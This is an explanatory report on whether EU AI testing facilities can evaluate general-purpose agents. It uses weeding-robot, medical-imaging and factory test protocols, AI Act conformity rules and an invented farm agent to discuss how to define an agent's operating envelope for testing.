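# Can product conformity testing facilities evaluate general-purpose AI agents?

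## What product testing facilities do and what a general-purpose agent is

Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs) are networks of sites in the European Union where makers can test AI products in realistic conditions before selling them. The EU and its member states fund four: agrifoodTEF for farming and food, TEF-Health for health care, AI-MATTERS for manufacturing and CitCom.ai for cities. The sites offer equipment, data and staff, and the typical client brings a product with one job, such as a robot that pulls weeds or software that flags tumours on a scan. A general-purpose agent, by contrast, is an AI system that plans and acts through software tools over many steps, on tasks its provider has not listed in advance. Companies already use agents for ordinary work, so somebody has to judge whether they are safe and good enough. The TEFs are an obvious candidate because they have public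 money and test AI every week, but it is less clear whether they can evaluate general-purpose agents.

For example, a farm might buy a general-purpose agent that directs a weeding robot, orders supplies and answers the farm's e-mail. The robot is the sort of product agrifoodTEF tests. Ordering supplies and answering e-mail have little to do with field work, and the farmer may later ask the agent to fill in subsidy forms too.

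### The four facilities

All four projects started on 1 January 2023, according to SwissCore's *Testing facilities serving EU innovation*. Each "facility" is a consortium rather than a building. It runs several nodes, which may have smaller satellites, such as a test farm. This structure comes from the European Commission's answers to applicants' questions, reproduced in *Concept of Testing and Experimentation Facilities* by Charité, the Berlin university hospital that leads TEF-Health. agrifoodTEF began with nodes in Italy, Germany and France and satellites in four other countries. CitCom.ai's *TEF Nodes* lists a testbed for energy-efficient lighting, as well as physical and digital testbeds in Tampere, Finland. AI-MATTERS offered manufacturers about 290 services by early 2024, according to its coordinator in Ritzau's *European testing and experimentation facilities xTEF are open for business*.

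The European Commission puts each budget at 40 to 60 million euros and the total at over 220 million. Half comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for bringing digital technology into use, and the rest from national, regional or private sources and the partners' own resources. The funding plan covered five years. What happens afterwards is unsettled: CoordinaTEF's *Europe's AI Testing and Experimentation Facilities at the European AI Innovation Month* lists the long-term sustainability of the four among the topics of a Brussels event in November 2026. (CoordinaTEF is the project that coordinates them.)

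The facilities take products that already work in the lab but have not yet reached customers. These products are at "technology readiness levels" 6 to 8, on a scale that runs from 1, where researchers have observed a basic principle, to 9, where the finished system works in everyday use. At level 4 the technology works in a laboratory. At level 6 a prototype works in a realistic setting, at level 7 it works in the real setting, and at level 8 the complete system has passed its qualification tests.

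Using that scale requires a known setting, which makes the farm's agent hard to rate. The agent may be at level 9 for answering e-mail, having done so for thousands of firms, but nobody has yet let it steer this robot through a field of sugar beet.

The clients are technology providers, mainly small and medium-sized firms, which get the services free or at a reduced price while the public funding lasts. Larger companies pay list prices. In the invented case, the client would be the company that makes the agent or fits it to the robot, not the farm. A farmer who wants to try a technology before buying it would go to one of the European Digital Innovation Hubs, regional advice centres that offer a "test before invest" service. The Commission did expect end-users, such as farmers, to help define test scenarios and metrics at the facilities.

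### Testing is not certification

A testing facility gives its client a report but does not certify the product. In the questions and answers that Charité reproduces, the Commission told applicants that the facilities do not replace certification bodies, though it welcomed expertise in ISO 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing laboratories. agrifoodTEF describes the report as clear, independent and for use with customers, partners and investors, but does not mention using it with authorities.

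A notified body is an organisation that a state has designated to carry out third-party conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets the legal requirements for sale. The designation does not extend to a consortium that the organisation belongs to. TEF-Health can understandably be mistaken for a notified body because its 51 partners include "notified certification bodies and metrology authorities", as its coordinator said in the launch press release that FIWARE published.

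Two other institutions have similar names. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme in which a provider develops and tests an AI system with an authority before sale. According to the European Commission's *A brief guide about the European AI innovation ecosystem* (2025), the facilities offer technical support and a physical environment, while the sandboxes offer legal guidance from the authorities. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, also provides for "Union AI testing support structures", which the Commission designates under *Article 84*. These structures help market surveillance authorities and are separate from the four facilities.

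### From legal requirement to CE mark

Under EU product law, lawmakers state the result a product must achieve, engineers write down ways of achieving it, and the manufacturer is responsible throughout. For AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, the work is divided as follows.

| Link | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Essential requirements | The law sets out what the system must achieve, for example in accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity | European Parliament and Council |
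| Harmonised standards | Experts turn the requirements into technical specifications | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request; the Commission then cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal |
| Testing | Somebody measures how the system performs | The provider, a laboratory or a testing facility |
| Conformity assessment | Somebody compares all the evidence with the requirements | The provider itself or a notified body |
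| Declaration and CE mark | The provider declares conformity and affixes the mark | The provider |
| Market surveillance | Inspectors check systems on sale and can order changes or withdrawal | National authorities and, for some systems, the Commission's AI Office |

Standards are voluntary, but a provider that follows one cited in the Official Journal gets a presumption of conformity, so an authority that disagrees has to show why. The standards for AI are late. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that by early 2026 only the standard on quality management had completed its public enquiry, while the other main ones were confidential working drafts. The standards bodies were aiming for the end of the year. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", gives the delay as a reason for postponing the duties themselves,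 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until a cited standard exists, a facility and its client have to work out for themselves what an "appropriate level of accuracy" is.

A third party makes the final assessment less often than outsiders tend to think. For most of the listed sensitive uses, Article 43(2) prescribes internal control, "which does not provide for the involvement of a notified body" (text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*). The exception is biometric systems, whose providers may use internal control if they have applied the relevant standards and otherwise need a notified body. AI inside a regulated product follows the procedure in that product's own law. The weeding robot is a machine, and the Omnibus largely removed machinery from the AI Act's direct scope. The Commission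 must instead write matching AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

A testing facility runs tests, and others can use its results. According to *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026), technical test environments can generate evidence in a provider's self-assessment, a regulatory sandbox and an assessment by a notified body. Measuring how a product performs is separate from judging whether that performance is acceptable. An older European Commission guidance paper makes the same distinction, describing inspection and certification as going beyond simple testing. For example, a test engineer can record that a robot stopped in front of a dummy in 98 of 100 runs, but somebody else must decide whether that is enough.

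The AI Act gives the facilities a modest role. Older pages cite Article 53 for the sandbox rules because they follow the 2021 proposal, but the final text has these rules in Articles 57 and 58. In the European Commission's edition of *Article 58*, paragraph 2(f) requires arrangements that help the facilities, among many others, to take part in sandboxes, and paragraph 3 has authorities direct prospective providers to the facilities where relevant. The Omnibus did not change either paragraph. *Recital 145* adds that the facilities can give technical and scientific support to those who must comply. *Recital 147*, in Mishcon de Reya's edition, says the Commission should make it easier for laboratories and expert panels that work on conformity assessment under other product laws to use the facilities. Recitals explain a law but are not binding, and none of these passages gives legal force to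 a facility's test result.

### What a general-purpose agent consists of

The AI Act does not define "agent". Nannini and colleagues regard this as deliberate, since the Act regulates AI systems whatever their architecture. In July 2026 the European Union added "Agentic AI" to the Act, without defining it, under "emerging AI technologies" in a list of codes that set which types of system a notified body may assess. Engineers' usage is more helpful. Nannini and colleagues describe an agent as a system that breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls external tools, carries out intermediate steps without asking permission for each, changes things in the outside world and adjusts its plan to the results. They consider tool use the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own.

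Such a system has four parts. The model, usually a large language model, takes in text and often images and produces text. The scaffold is the software that turns the model into an agent by giving it tools, memory and instructions. Tools are the programs the agent uses to act. On the farm, these are the robot's control interface, the supplier's order page and the mailbox. Memory is whatever the scaffold stores and later shows to the model, such as a note that the north field floods in March.

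Suppose a neighbour writes to ask that the robot stay off a shared strip until Friday because of beehives. The scaffold passes the message to the model, along with the standing instructions and a list of the tools. The model outputs a request to open the robot's schedule, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the schedule. The model then outputs a request to change the route, and the scaffold sends the change to the robot. This exchange continues until the model drafts a polite answer and stops. The model produces only text, which the scaffold turns into movement. The farm could keep the same model and get quite different behaviour by changing the scaffold, for example by adding a rule that a person must approve every change of route.

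The law also separates these parts. Nannini and colleagues point out that when an agent is built on another company's general-purpose model, the model and the system are regulated separately, often with a different company responsible for each.

By the end of 2026, agents can do a good deal of office and software work. The strongest agents, working alone or in large teams, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The catalogue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* includes agents that process refunds, screen job applications, match invoices to orders and trigger payment, and write, test and deploy code. It sorts agents by trade, with one row for customer service and another for finance. The farm's agent belongs in several rows, which raises the separate problem of how the law should classify it. Testing would be needed to show how far an agent's office and software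 skills carry over to operating a machine with blades.

### Frontier capability evaluation

AI models undergo a separate kind of testing. Frontier capability evaluations test what the most capable models can do, especially what could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Evaluators typically give the model hard tasks in a closed computer environment and try to bring out its full ability with better prompts, tools and sometimes extra training, a process called elicitation. They then compare the result with a danger threshold or with what human experts achieve. AI developers, government institutes and independent groups all run these evaluations.

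Frontier evaluation has nearly the opposite purpose to product testing. A testing facility checks whether a product reliably meets a minimum standard under stated conditions, while a frontier evaluator looks for the most a model can do. For the farm's agent, a product tester would check whether it keeps the robot away from people in low sun, while a frontier evaluator would check whether the model inside it could break into the supplier's server if somebody tried hard to make it do so. A buyer has reason to care about both results, and neither can replace the other. The two are also legally separate. The AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and these duties do not lead to a CE mark.

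### Three things that could transfer

Whether product testing facilities can evaluate agents is three separate questions, because their equipment and sites, their test methods, and the legal form of their verdicts could each be usable for agents even if the other two were not.

Equipment and sites look like the easiest case. A field with real weeds, mud and a safety driver is as useful for testing a robot controlled by an agent as for testing any other robot. But half of the farm agent's work is email and online ordering, and testing that requires simulated suppliers and correspondents, and logs of every tool call. The facilities must offer remote as well as physical access, and the Commission's plan allowed for simulation, so whether a site can test this work depends partly on what it chooses to build.

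Test methods are a harder problem. A company that approaches agrifoodTEF first describes its technology, use case and target market, and the experts design the test plan from that description. An agent's provider can describe the technology but not a fixed use case, because customers choose the task with each request. Frontier evaluation techniques do not need a fixed use case, but they were designed to find dangerous abilities, and a farmer cannot use a low hacking score to judge whether the weeding will go well.

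The legal rules for conformity verdicts make general-purpose agents hard to assess, and better equipment cannot fix this. A provider uses a CE mark to declare that a product meets listed requirements for its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider specifies. According to VDE, a German testing and certification organisation, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, unless the provider planned and documented the change beforehand. Both rules work only if the product can be described and stays roughly as described. A testing facility could not issue a conformity verdict even for an ordinary weeding robot. It is uncertain whether anyone could issue one for a general-purpose agent unless the provider first limits the agent to a written set of tasks, tools and permissions.

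## How a facility tests a product with one stated purpose

A product test starts from the provider's statement of what the product is for. Suppose the farm buys the weeding robot without the agent. The manufacturer might state that the robot removes weeds within rows of sugar beet, from the two-leaf to the eight-leaf stage, on slopes of up to 10%. The test engineer then knows which plants to sow and when to test, and does not need to test the robot on potatoes.

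The manufacturer also analyses the hazards: what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would do. A blade could touch a person, the robot could drive onto a road, or low sun could blind the camera so that the robot takes beet for weeds. Some hazards lead to a change in the design. Others become test conditions, so the engineer schedules some runs in low sun. (Emergency stops and other safety functions get tests of their own.)

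Nobody can measure "weeds well", so the engineer replaces it with properties that have numbers. Two are basic for a weeding robot:

- weeds removed = (weeds before − weeds after) ÷ weeds before
- crop preserved = intact crop plants after ÷ intact crop plants before

A test of a weeding robot needs to measure both the share of weeds removed and the share of the crop preserved, because a robot could remove 100% of the weeds by tearing out every plant, or preserve 100% of the crop by standing still.

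The protocol specifies how to obtain these numbers, down to the smallest seedling that counts as a weed. It also specifies the ground truth, which is the answer the engineer treats as correct, such as an expert's count. The acceptance criterion is the result needed to pass. For example, the manufacturer might require the robot to remove 85% of weeds and preserve 98% of the crop on each of three soils. The criterion has to be set before the test, because anyone who sets it after seeing the results can make almost any robot pass.

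The robot starts work only after that. The engineer repeats the runs under varied conditions, estimates how uncertain the measurements are and writes the report.

### Weeding robots

The ROSE Challenge, a French competition for weeding robots held from 2018 to 2021, has an unusually detailed public protocol. *Validation de méthodologies d'évaluation de solutions de désherbage autonomes* (Regnier, Avrin and colleagues, 2021) describes how LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory, and INRAE, the national institute for agricultural research, tested robots from four teams on a four-hectare field at Montoldre in central France.

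Each robot only had to weed a 10 cm wide band along the crop row, and the organisers cleared the space between rows. A contractor sowed maize and beans, and among them four weed species at 27 seeds per metre of row. Two of the weed species spread flat and two grow upright.

The organisers assigned plots to teams by lot. Each plot was 46.5 metres long, with ten metres for adjusting the robot. On another ten metres, the organisers laid plastic discs at the foot of the plants, yellow for weeds and blue for crop, so that a robot that detected plants poorly could still show how well its tool worked. A further 23 metres had no discs, so the robot had to tell weeds from crop itself as well as destroy the weeds. In the maize plots, which had two rows, that stretch had about 1,240 weed seeds and room for about 300 maize plants, so a robot that destroyed three maize plants lost one percentage point.

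LNE and INRAE tested the robots' vision separately, on photographs the robots took while driving along a shared plot. Human experts outlined and labelled every plant in 250 photographs drawn at random, and a second expert repeated the work on a tenth of the images as a check. The score was an error rate:

error rate = (missed plants + invented plants + 2 × confused plants) ÷ plants in the experts' labels

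If the experts mark 200 plants and the robot misses 12, reports 8 that are not there and identifies 10 as the wrong kind, its error rate is (12 + 8 + 20) ÷ 200, or 20%, because each plant identified as the wrong kind counts twice. Separate scores for vision and tool help a team find out why its robot failed, which the overall score cannot do.

In the field, two trained people counted the plants independently, and a third stepped in if their counts differed by more than 10%. They counted before the run, after it and again about three days later. The organisers could not control soil and light, so they recorded soil moisture, soil temperature and weather every day, clay content once at the start, and brightness with light meters. Teams used these measurements to choose their own day. ROSE treated good timing as part of the job, which is fair to a skilled operator, but it means the scores come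 from days that the teams thought suitable. In 2020 the pandemic delayed the campaign from early summer to October, and the different weather made the results harder to interpret.

ROSE compared the robots with one another and with a plot weeded by herbicide. Because it was a competition, it could pick a winner without setting a pass mark. *Challenge Rose-BipBip*, from LaBRI, a computer science laboratory that took part in the BipBip project, names that project as the winner. A buyer would still have to decide what share of the weeds a robot must remove.

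Future Farming's *Test* (2022) reports scores from a smaller Dutch test. A researcher from Wageningen University & Research tried one prototype weeding robot in onions and another in carrots, on three plots each. The onion robot removed between 30.8% and 64.5% of the weeds, with an average of 47.1%. The carrot robot removed between 33.3% and 81.4%, with an average of 64.2%. Neither damaged the crop. The researcher looked only for weeds still visible above ground right after the run and did not return to see what grew back.

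Three plots are too few to measure either robot's performance precisely. If 47.1% is a simple average, the onion robot's middle plot must have scored about 46%, and the usual 95% confidence interval for its average on such plots runs from about 5% to 89%. Miscounting adds far less uncertainty. Counts of 100 and 109 weeds could both be acceptable under the ROSE rule. If 20 weeds remain, the robot has removed 80% by one count and 82% by the other. Most of the uncertainty comes from differences between patches of field, and only testing more plots will reduce it.

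agrifoodTEF now offers both field and bench tests. In the Austrian field trials described in agrifoodTEF's *Testing of weeding performance*, staff record soil and weather, count weeds and crop plants before and after the run, and report numbers and ground cover. The season normally lasts from April to June. The client can choose the crop, the location and the number of repetitions, so a client on a small budget could end up with an interval as wide as the Dutch one.

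INRAE's test bench at Montoldre works all year. agrifoodTEF's *Qualification of Intelligent Weeding Technologies* explains that the bench simulates mixtures of crops and weeds, compares the plants the machine reports with those actually there, and checks whether the tool hit its target. A test takes two to four weeks. The bench avoids problems with weather but makes the test somewhat less realistic. The Wageningen researcher had planned to use plastic weeds, a common way to standardise such tests, but dropped the idea because the carrot robot's cameras did not detect them. A facility therefore has to check that the machine, as well as the staff, can recognise an artificial weed as a weed.

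### Repeating a result, and ISO/IEC 17025

A result is repeatable if the same laboratory, with the same staff, equipment and method, gets nearly the same number again soon afterwards. It is reproducible if another laboratory, with its own staff and equipment, gets nearly the same number for the same product.

A test of software that labels stored photographs is easy to repeat, since anyone can run the program on the same photographs again. But a plot can be weeded only once, so the ROSE organisers had to prepare plots of equal difficulty. They fixed the sowing density and the pattern of discs. For instance, where a single marked weed stood between two crop plants, it was more than 3 cm from the crop in two out of three cases.

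Checking whether a protocol works elsewhere requires trying it at another site. ROSE's European successor, the Agri-Food Competition for Robot Evaluation (ACRE), added a farm with a different soil at Cornaredo, near Milan. Politecnico di Milano's *ACRE* (2023) reports a campaign there in May 2023. In *On the Design of the Agri-Food Competition for Robot Evaluation (ACRE)*, Bertoglio, Fontana and colleagues count repeatability and reproducibility among the competition's challenges because nobody can fully control a field. Even with a shared protocol, the organisers would have to test the same robot at both sites and compare the numbers to show that the results are reproducible. The vision test is easier to repeat elsewhere because the organisers published their labelled images as *The ACRE Crop-Weed Dataset* (2023).

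Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 gives outsiders a reason to trust a laboratory's results. Assessors from a national accreditation body watch staff carry out tests and review the records. The laboratory must be impartial, so neither the client nor anyone else with a stake in the result may influence its work. Its staff must be competent, and its instruments must be calibrated through an unbroken chain of comparisons back to recognised measurement standards. It must also estimate its measurement uncertainty, keep records that would let somebody repeat the test, and compare its results with those of other laboratories where it can.

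The standard allows a laboratory to develop its own method instead of using an official one, if it validates the method first. The ROSE organisers did roughly this when they held two trial campaigns, in 2018 and 2019, to correct the protocol before the official campaigns.

A laboratory that declares a pass or a fail must also state its decision rule, meaning how it treats results close to the limit. Suppose a robot removes 86% of the weeds, with an uncertainty of four points either way, and the acceptance criterion is 85%. The robot passes under the simplest rule but fails under a cautious rule that adds the uncertainty to the limit, because it would then need 89%. Both rules are legitimate, so a reader learns little from a "pass" without knowing which rule the laboratory used.

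A laboratory's accreditation covers only the tests on a specific list. agrifoodTEF's *Autonomous Precision Spraying for Plant Nurseries* describes how the Flemish research institute ILVO evaluated a robot's sprayer in its accredited spray laboratory and also tested the robot's battery capacity and powertrain. A buyer who wants accredited results for the battery would have to check whether ILVO's accreditation covers that test.

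### Devices that read medical images

The stated purpose of a program that looks for cancer in mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) must specify whether it examines healthy women in a screening programme or patients with symptoms, and whether it assists a radiologist or decides alone. The two basic measures resemble those for the weeding robot. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the program flags, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it does not flag. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025) cover both in *ESR Essentials*, in their advice to radiologists on choosing measures that fit the clinical goal.

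The stated purpose matters because the share of flagged women who have cancer depends on how common cancer is among the women tested. If a program with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity screens 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, it finds 54 cancers, misses 6 and flags 497 healthy women, so only about one in ten flagged women has cancer. If half the women in the test set had cancer, about 19 in 20 women flagged by the same program would have it. Test data for a screening product must therefore resemble a screening population, or the engineer must correct for the difference.

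The ground truth should rest on more than another radiologist's opinion. It can be a biopsy for women with cancer, and a later examination that found no cancer for the others. Radiologists serve as reference readers who judge the same images as the program, and the engineer compares their sensitivity and specificity with the program's.

*VAI-B* (Cossío, Schurz and colleagues, 2023) describes a Swedish platform for such comparisons, which started with three commercial programs and data from three hospitals. The companies do not get the test images, so they cannot tune their programs to them, and the hospitals do not get the companies' code. The program analyses old examinations with known outcomes, and evaluators compare its answers with what radiologists decided at the time (Collective Minds, *Vai-B, AI validation at scale*). This test is easy to repeat, but it does not measure how radiologists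 would react to the program's advice in a clinic, because they read the images years ago without it.

An average can hide a group of patients for whom a device works badly. If a program finds 93% of cancers in the four-fifths of patients with less dense breast tissue and 78% in the rest, its overall sensitivity is still 90%. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, specifies a benchmark for radiology programs that covers different places, genders and age groups, and also calls for checking how programs handle borderline cases (ITU, 2023). Test data must include enough cancers from every additional subgroup, which makes it expensive.

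TEF-Health lists 26 services for radiology, more than for any other medical field, but judging by their summaries, none of the eleven cases TEF-Health (2026) has published concerns a program that reads scans. The closest is Cardio.AI, which analyses electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. According to slides from a European Commission (2026) webinar, the program was already in clinical use for validation studies, but a notified body had raised questions and auditors had found gaps in the company's quality management. A Portuguese partner of TEF-Health revised the technical documentation and helped the company respond. Cardio.AI then obtained its CE mark as a medical device. The facility's documented contribution was paperwork and regulatory advice, which a small company may need as much as another test.

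### Robots in a factory

The AI-MATTERS case concerns software that plans work for several robots at once. CASP, a company that makes production planning software, had a module that assigns tasks to robots and replans when conditions change. The European Commission's *From Testing to Deployment* gives these results from the test:

| Property | Published result |
|---|---|
| Collision avoidance between robots | 100% |
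| Motion planning accuracy | 96% |
| Use of available resources | 85% |
| System uptime during the test | 100% |
| Time to reconfigure the system | 5.5 hours for minor adjustments, down from 1–2 months |

These properties matter to a factory, but the published account omits the number of runs, the protocol and the definition of "planning accuracy". A 100% collision-free result could come from ten runs or ten thousand. The improvement in reconfiguration time is also hard to judge, unless the earlier figure of one to two months also referred to minor adjustments. CASP may well have received a fuller report, but outsiders cannot use the published figures to compare its module with a competitor's.

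A planning problem often has many good solutions, so the engineer tests how a plan performs instead of comparing it with a single correct answer. The engineer can stop a machine, block a path or delay a part, and then check that the robots finish every job on time without touching each other. For small problems, the engineer can also calculate exactly how far the plan is from the best possible one.

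### Four conditions behind these tests

All three tests depend on a known task, an agreed right answer, a bounded environment and a stable product.

| Condition | Weeding robot | Mammogram program | Factory planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known task | Remove weeds within the row | Flag signs of cancer at screening | Assign tasks and paths to robots |
| Agreed right answer | Experts' labels and counts | Biopsies and later examinations | Jobs finished on time, no collisions |
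| Bounded environment | Chosen crops and weeds, recorded soil and light | Stated patient group and X-ray equipment | One production line |
| Stable product | Same tool and settings throughout | One version of the program | One version of the module |

Engineers need to know the task to choose the runs. They also need to agree on the right answer, or two competent engineers may score the same run differently. They can't test in every field in Europe, so they have to set bounds on the environment and state in the report where the numbers apply. If the product changes after the test, for example through a software update, the numbers are for a version the customer no longer has.

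Real products meet these conditions only approximately. The ROSE experts had a label for plants they could not identify. The Dutch researcher saw both robots struggle with a red weed that nobody had planned for, and he could not explain why. Test engineers can accept such gaps as long as they are small enough to write down. The gaps are larger for the farm's agent because, although engineers can count the weeds it leaves standing, two sensible people may disagree about the best reply to a neighbour's complaint.

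### Existing services for language models and agents

Two of the facilities already evaluate software of this kind. agrifoodTEF's *Assessment and evaluation of applied natural language processing* describes a remote service that research organisations in Sweden and Spain offer for products that process human language. The client gives the evaluators access to its platform. Over several weeks they assess quality, performance, limitations and bias, then deliver a report with their method and recommended improvements. The description does not specify particular measures or a pass mark, and the evaluators agree the details with each client. This suits a company that wants to improve its product, but reports for different clients may not be comparable.

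A shared set of questions would make comparison easier. The Center for Digital Agriculture (2026) at the University of Illinois, which is not part of the European facilities, leads a consortium that has built one for farming advice, called AI AgriBench. It measures how accurately chatbots and specialised advisory tools answer questions about growing crops. It could test the agent's answers to a farmer's questions about sugar beet, but not whether the agent orders the right amount of seed.

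TEF-Health has also tested agents at work. Health Force, a company that automates hospital administration, tried its AI agents for two months at ULS Coimbra, a public hospital group in Portugal. According to TEF-Health's *Health Force AI Pilot for Hospital Administrative Automation*, the work included designing a test protocol, observing how staff worked, and checking the agents' output, ease of use and compliance. People also checked the data for accuracy before publication. The product reached technology readiness level 6, which means it was demonstrated in a realistic setting.

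The partners made the agents testable by giving them one job. TEF-Health's *Health Force & ULS Coimbra* reports that the pilot centred on a single monthly administrative task and used non-clinical data. The evaluators therefore had a known task in a bounded environment, and hospital staff could check the output. They treated the agents much like any other product and did not test what else the agents could do.

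The same hospital group also tried software that automates purchasing, which is closer to the farm agent's task of placing orders. TEF-Health's *Evalyze Pilot for Procurement Process Optimization* says the pilot would examine ease of use, fit with existing work, time saved, errors avoided, and compliance with public procurement rules. An evaluator could check nearly the same things in an agent that buys seed and spare parts.

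Neither Health Force account includes an error rate. Both quote the company's founder, who said the pilot proved that the agents eliminate manual work. A hospital considering buying them would also want to know how many entries the agents got wrong and how many of those mistakes staff caught before publication.

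## Stating what is being assessed when the agent has no single purpose

The evaluators in Coimbra could test the hospital's agents because the partners had given those agents one administrative job. The farm's agent already has three jobs, and the farmer will think of more. Before picking a field or writing a test e-mail, the assessor has to decide whether to test the language model, the agent built on it, or the agent in one particular use.

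### Choosing the object

A test of the model feeds it text and scores the text that comes back. One developer or government institute can do this once, and everybody who builds on the model can use the result. But the model can't control the robot without a scaffold, so the farmer can learn little about the weeding from the result.

A test of the agent includes its scaffold, tools and memory. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, report a fault that a test of the model alone could easily miss. They ran an agent at a Vietnamese bank to screen new customers for links to money laundering, in a "shadow mode" where its decisions did not take effect. The agent handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a rule for converting Vietnamese names dropped the accents. A better model with the same rule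 might well have missed them too.

Where an agent is used also matters. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an agent that the AI company Anthropic let run a small office shop. By late 2025 an improved version was doing much better in Anthropic's offices. But when the Wall Street Journal tried the same system in its own building, the agent ordered live fish, let a games console go for free and ran up a loss of more than $1,000. Models have improved a great deal since, but the comparison is still useful because the agent was the same at both sites and the customers were different.

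Testing the agent in one use therefore gives the farmer the most relevant result, but few other people can rely on that result. A result for this agent with this robot in sugar beet does not cover another farm that has a different robot and grows onions. The test report has to state plainly what was tested, because a provider has an incentive to advertise a result for one use as a result for the whole agent.

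### The farm agent's operating envelope

An operating envelope is the written set of tasks, tools, permissions and conditions within which the assessor tests the agent. Suppose the farm grows sugar beet on 80 hectares, has two employees, hires seasonal workers and has a public footpath along one field. The envelope might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Plan and start weeding runs in sugar beet; order seed, fuel and spare parts; answer e-mail about deliveries, visits and access to fields |
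| Tools | The robot's control interface, the order pages of two suppliers, the farm's mailbox, a weather service |
| Permissions | Start, stop and reroute the robot inside mapped fields; spend up to 500 euros per order; write to known contacts. The farmer approves larger orders and messages to strangers. The agent may not change the robot's safety settings |
| Conditions | Daylight, slopes of up to 10%, beet with two to eight leaves, an employee within ten minutes of the robot, one named version of the model and scaffold |
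| People affected | The farmer, employees, seasonal workers, neighbours, walkers, suppliers, anyone who writes to the farm |
| Excluded | Spraying, recruitment, managing staff, subsidy forms |

Tuan and Sanyal define an envelope formally, as a tuple ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩:

- Π is the set of actions the agent may take.
- Σ is the set of subject areas in which it may work.
- Φ is the set of safety properties that must always hold.
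- Γ is the set of regulatory rules that bind its decisions.
- Λ is its level of autonomy.

At level L0, the agent only suggests. At L1, it proposes a plan for a person to approve. At L2, it acts within its limits and asks when it is unsure, and at L3, it acts alone and reports afterwards. The worked example is an agent that looks for money laundering. It may flag suspicious transactions and file reports but not approve loans, and it must never tell a customer about a report on that customer.

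A run complies with the envelope only if every step does. If the agent takes forty steps to organise a day's weeding and one is a 600-euro order that the farmer has not approved, the whole run fails. Separate tests check whether the agent keeps to its limits.

The definition needs some adjustment because it sets one autonomy level for the whole agent, while the farm needs L2 for weeding and L0 for letters to strangers. The set of subject areas is a harder problem. A program can easily check whether "send an e-mail" is on the list of permitted actions, but it can less easily check whether the e-mail is about a delivery, a boundary dispute or a job, because that depends on what the words mean. The checker may have to be another language model, which can also make mistakes.

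Nannini and colleagues propose that the provider first make a complete list of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. They use eight scenarios to show that an agent's outward effects, not its internal design, determine which laws apply. On the farm, data protection law applies because the mailbox contains names and addresses, and machinery law applies because of the robot. Product liability law may also apply if a mistake causes damage.

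The inventory is a good basis for an envelope, and a test engineer would need most of it anyway. Its weakness is that a few tools can serve many purposes. The farm's agent has four tools, which are easy to list, but it can use the mailbox to confirm a delivery or to turn down a job applicant. The AI Act treats those two uses very differently. Listing "sends e-mail" is therefore not enough to classify the agent, and no inventory could list every purpose.

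### Intended purpose in the AI Act

The European Commission states in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the Act's existing definitions are sufficient to cover agents. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and usually has an interface, which makes it an AI system, so the rules for models and the rules for systems both apply. However, the Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary", and its AI Office has invited bids for technical help that includes evaluating agents' safety and security. The Commission is right that agents are not exempt from the Act merely because it has no separate category for them, but an assessor who knows which law applies still needs to know what to test.

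For systems, defining what is being assessed starts with the intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use for which the provider intends the system, including the specific context and conditions. The evidence is the provider's instructions, technical documentation, sales material and other statements. If the provider of the farm's agent advertises it on a website as "your new farm manager", that slogan is part of the evidence about its purpose.

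Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that the provider could have expected. For example, a farmer might ask the agent to rank applicants for harvest work even though the instructions exclude recruitment. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of such misuse, but providers of other systems do not have to. A provider that keeps its agent out of the high-risk class by excluding recruitment therefore also avoids having to study what happens when customers ignore the exclusion.

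For some time it was uncertain whether a provider could exclude high-risk uses with a disclaimer. Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's intended purpose is deemed to include high-risk uses if the provider's materials present it as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit it or exclude those uses. This holds particularly where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and foreseeable. A line in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. Limits have to be clear, concrete and the same in all materials.

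If a promotional video shows the agent sorting job applications from fruit pickers, the agent is high-risk under paragraph 12, even if its terms exclude recruitment. If the terms, manual, video and sales staff all describe an agent for weeding, purchasing and correspondence about deliveries, it is probably not high-risk, at least not because of its office work.

The European Commission published the draft guidelines for consultation on 19 May 2026. They were still a draft that summer, when Gardhouse and colleagues welcomed their "much-needed clarity". The final wording may differ, and even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Providers classify their own systems under the supervision of market surveillance authorities.

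Paragraph 12 is useful to a testing facility because the envelope an engineer needs to plan a test is close to the description a provider needs to limit its legal exposure. The facility can ask a client with an agent "for everything" to write one document for both purposes. If the client's website then promises more than the envelope allows, the test report covers less than the product the client is selling.

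### Which agents need an outside assessor

An AI system can become high-risk under the Act in two ways. It can have a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or the management of critical infrastructure. It can also fall under the product laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. In that case, the AI must itself be a regulated product or a "safety component" of one, and the law must require a third-party assessment for that kind of product.

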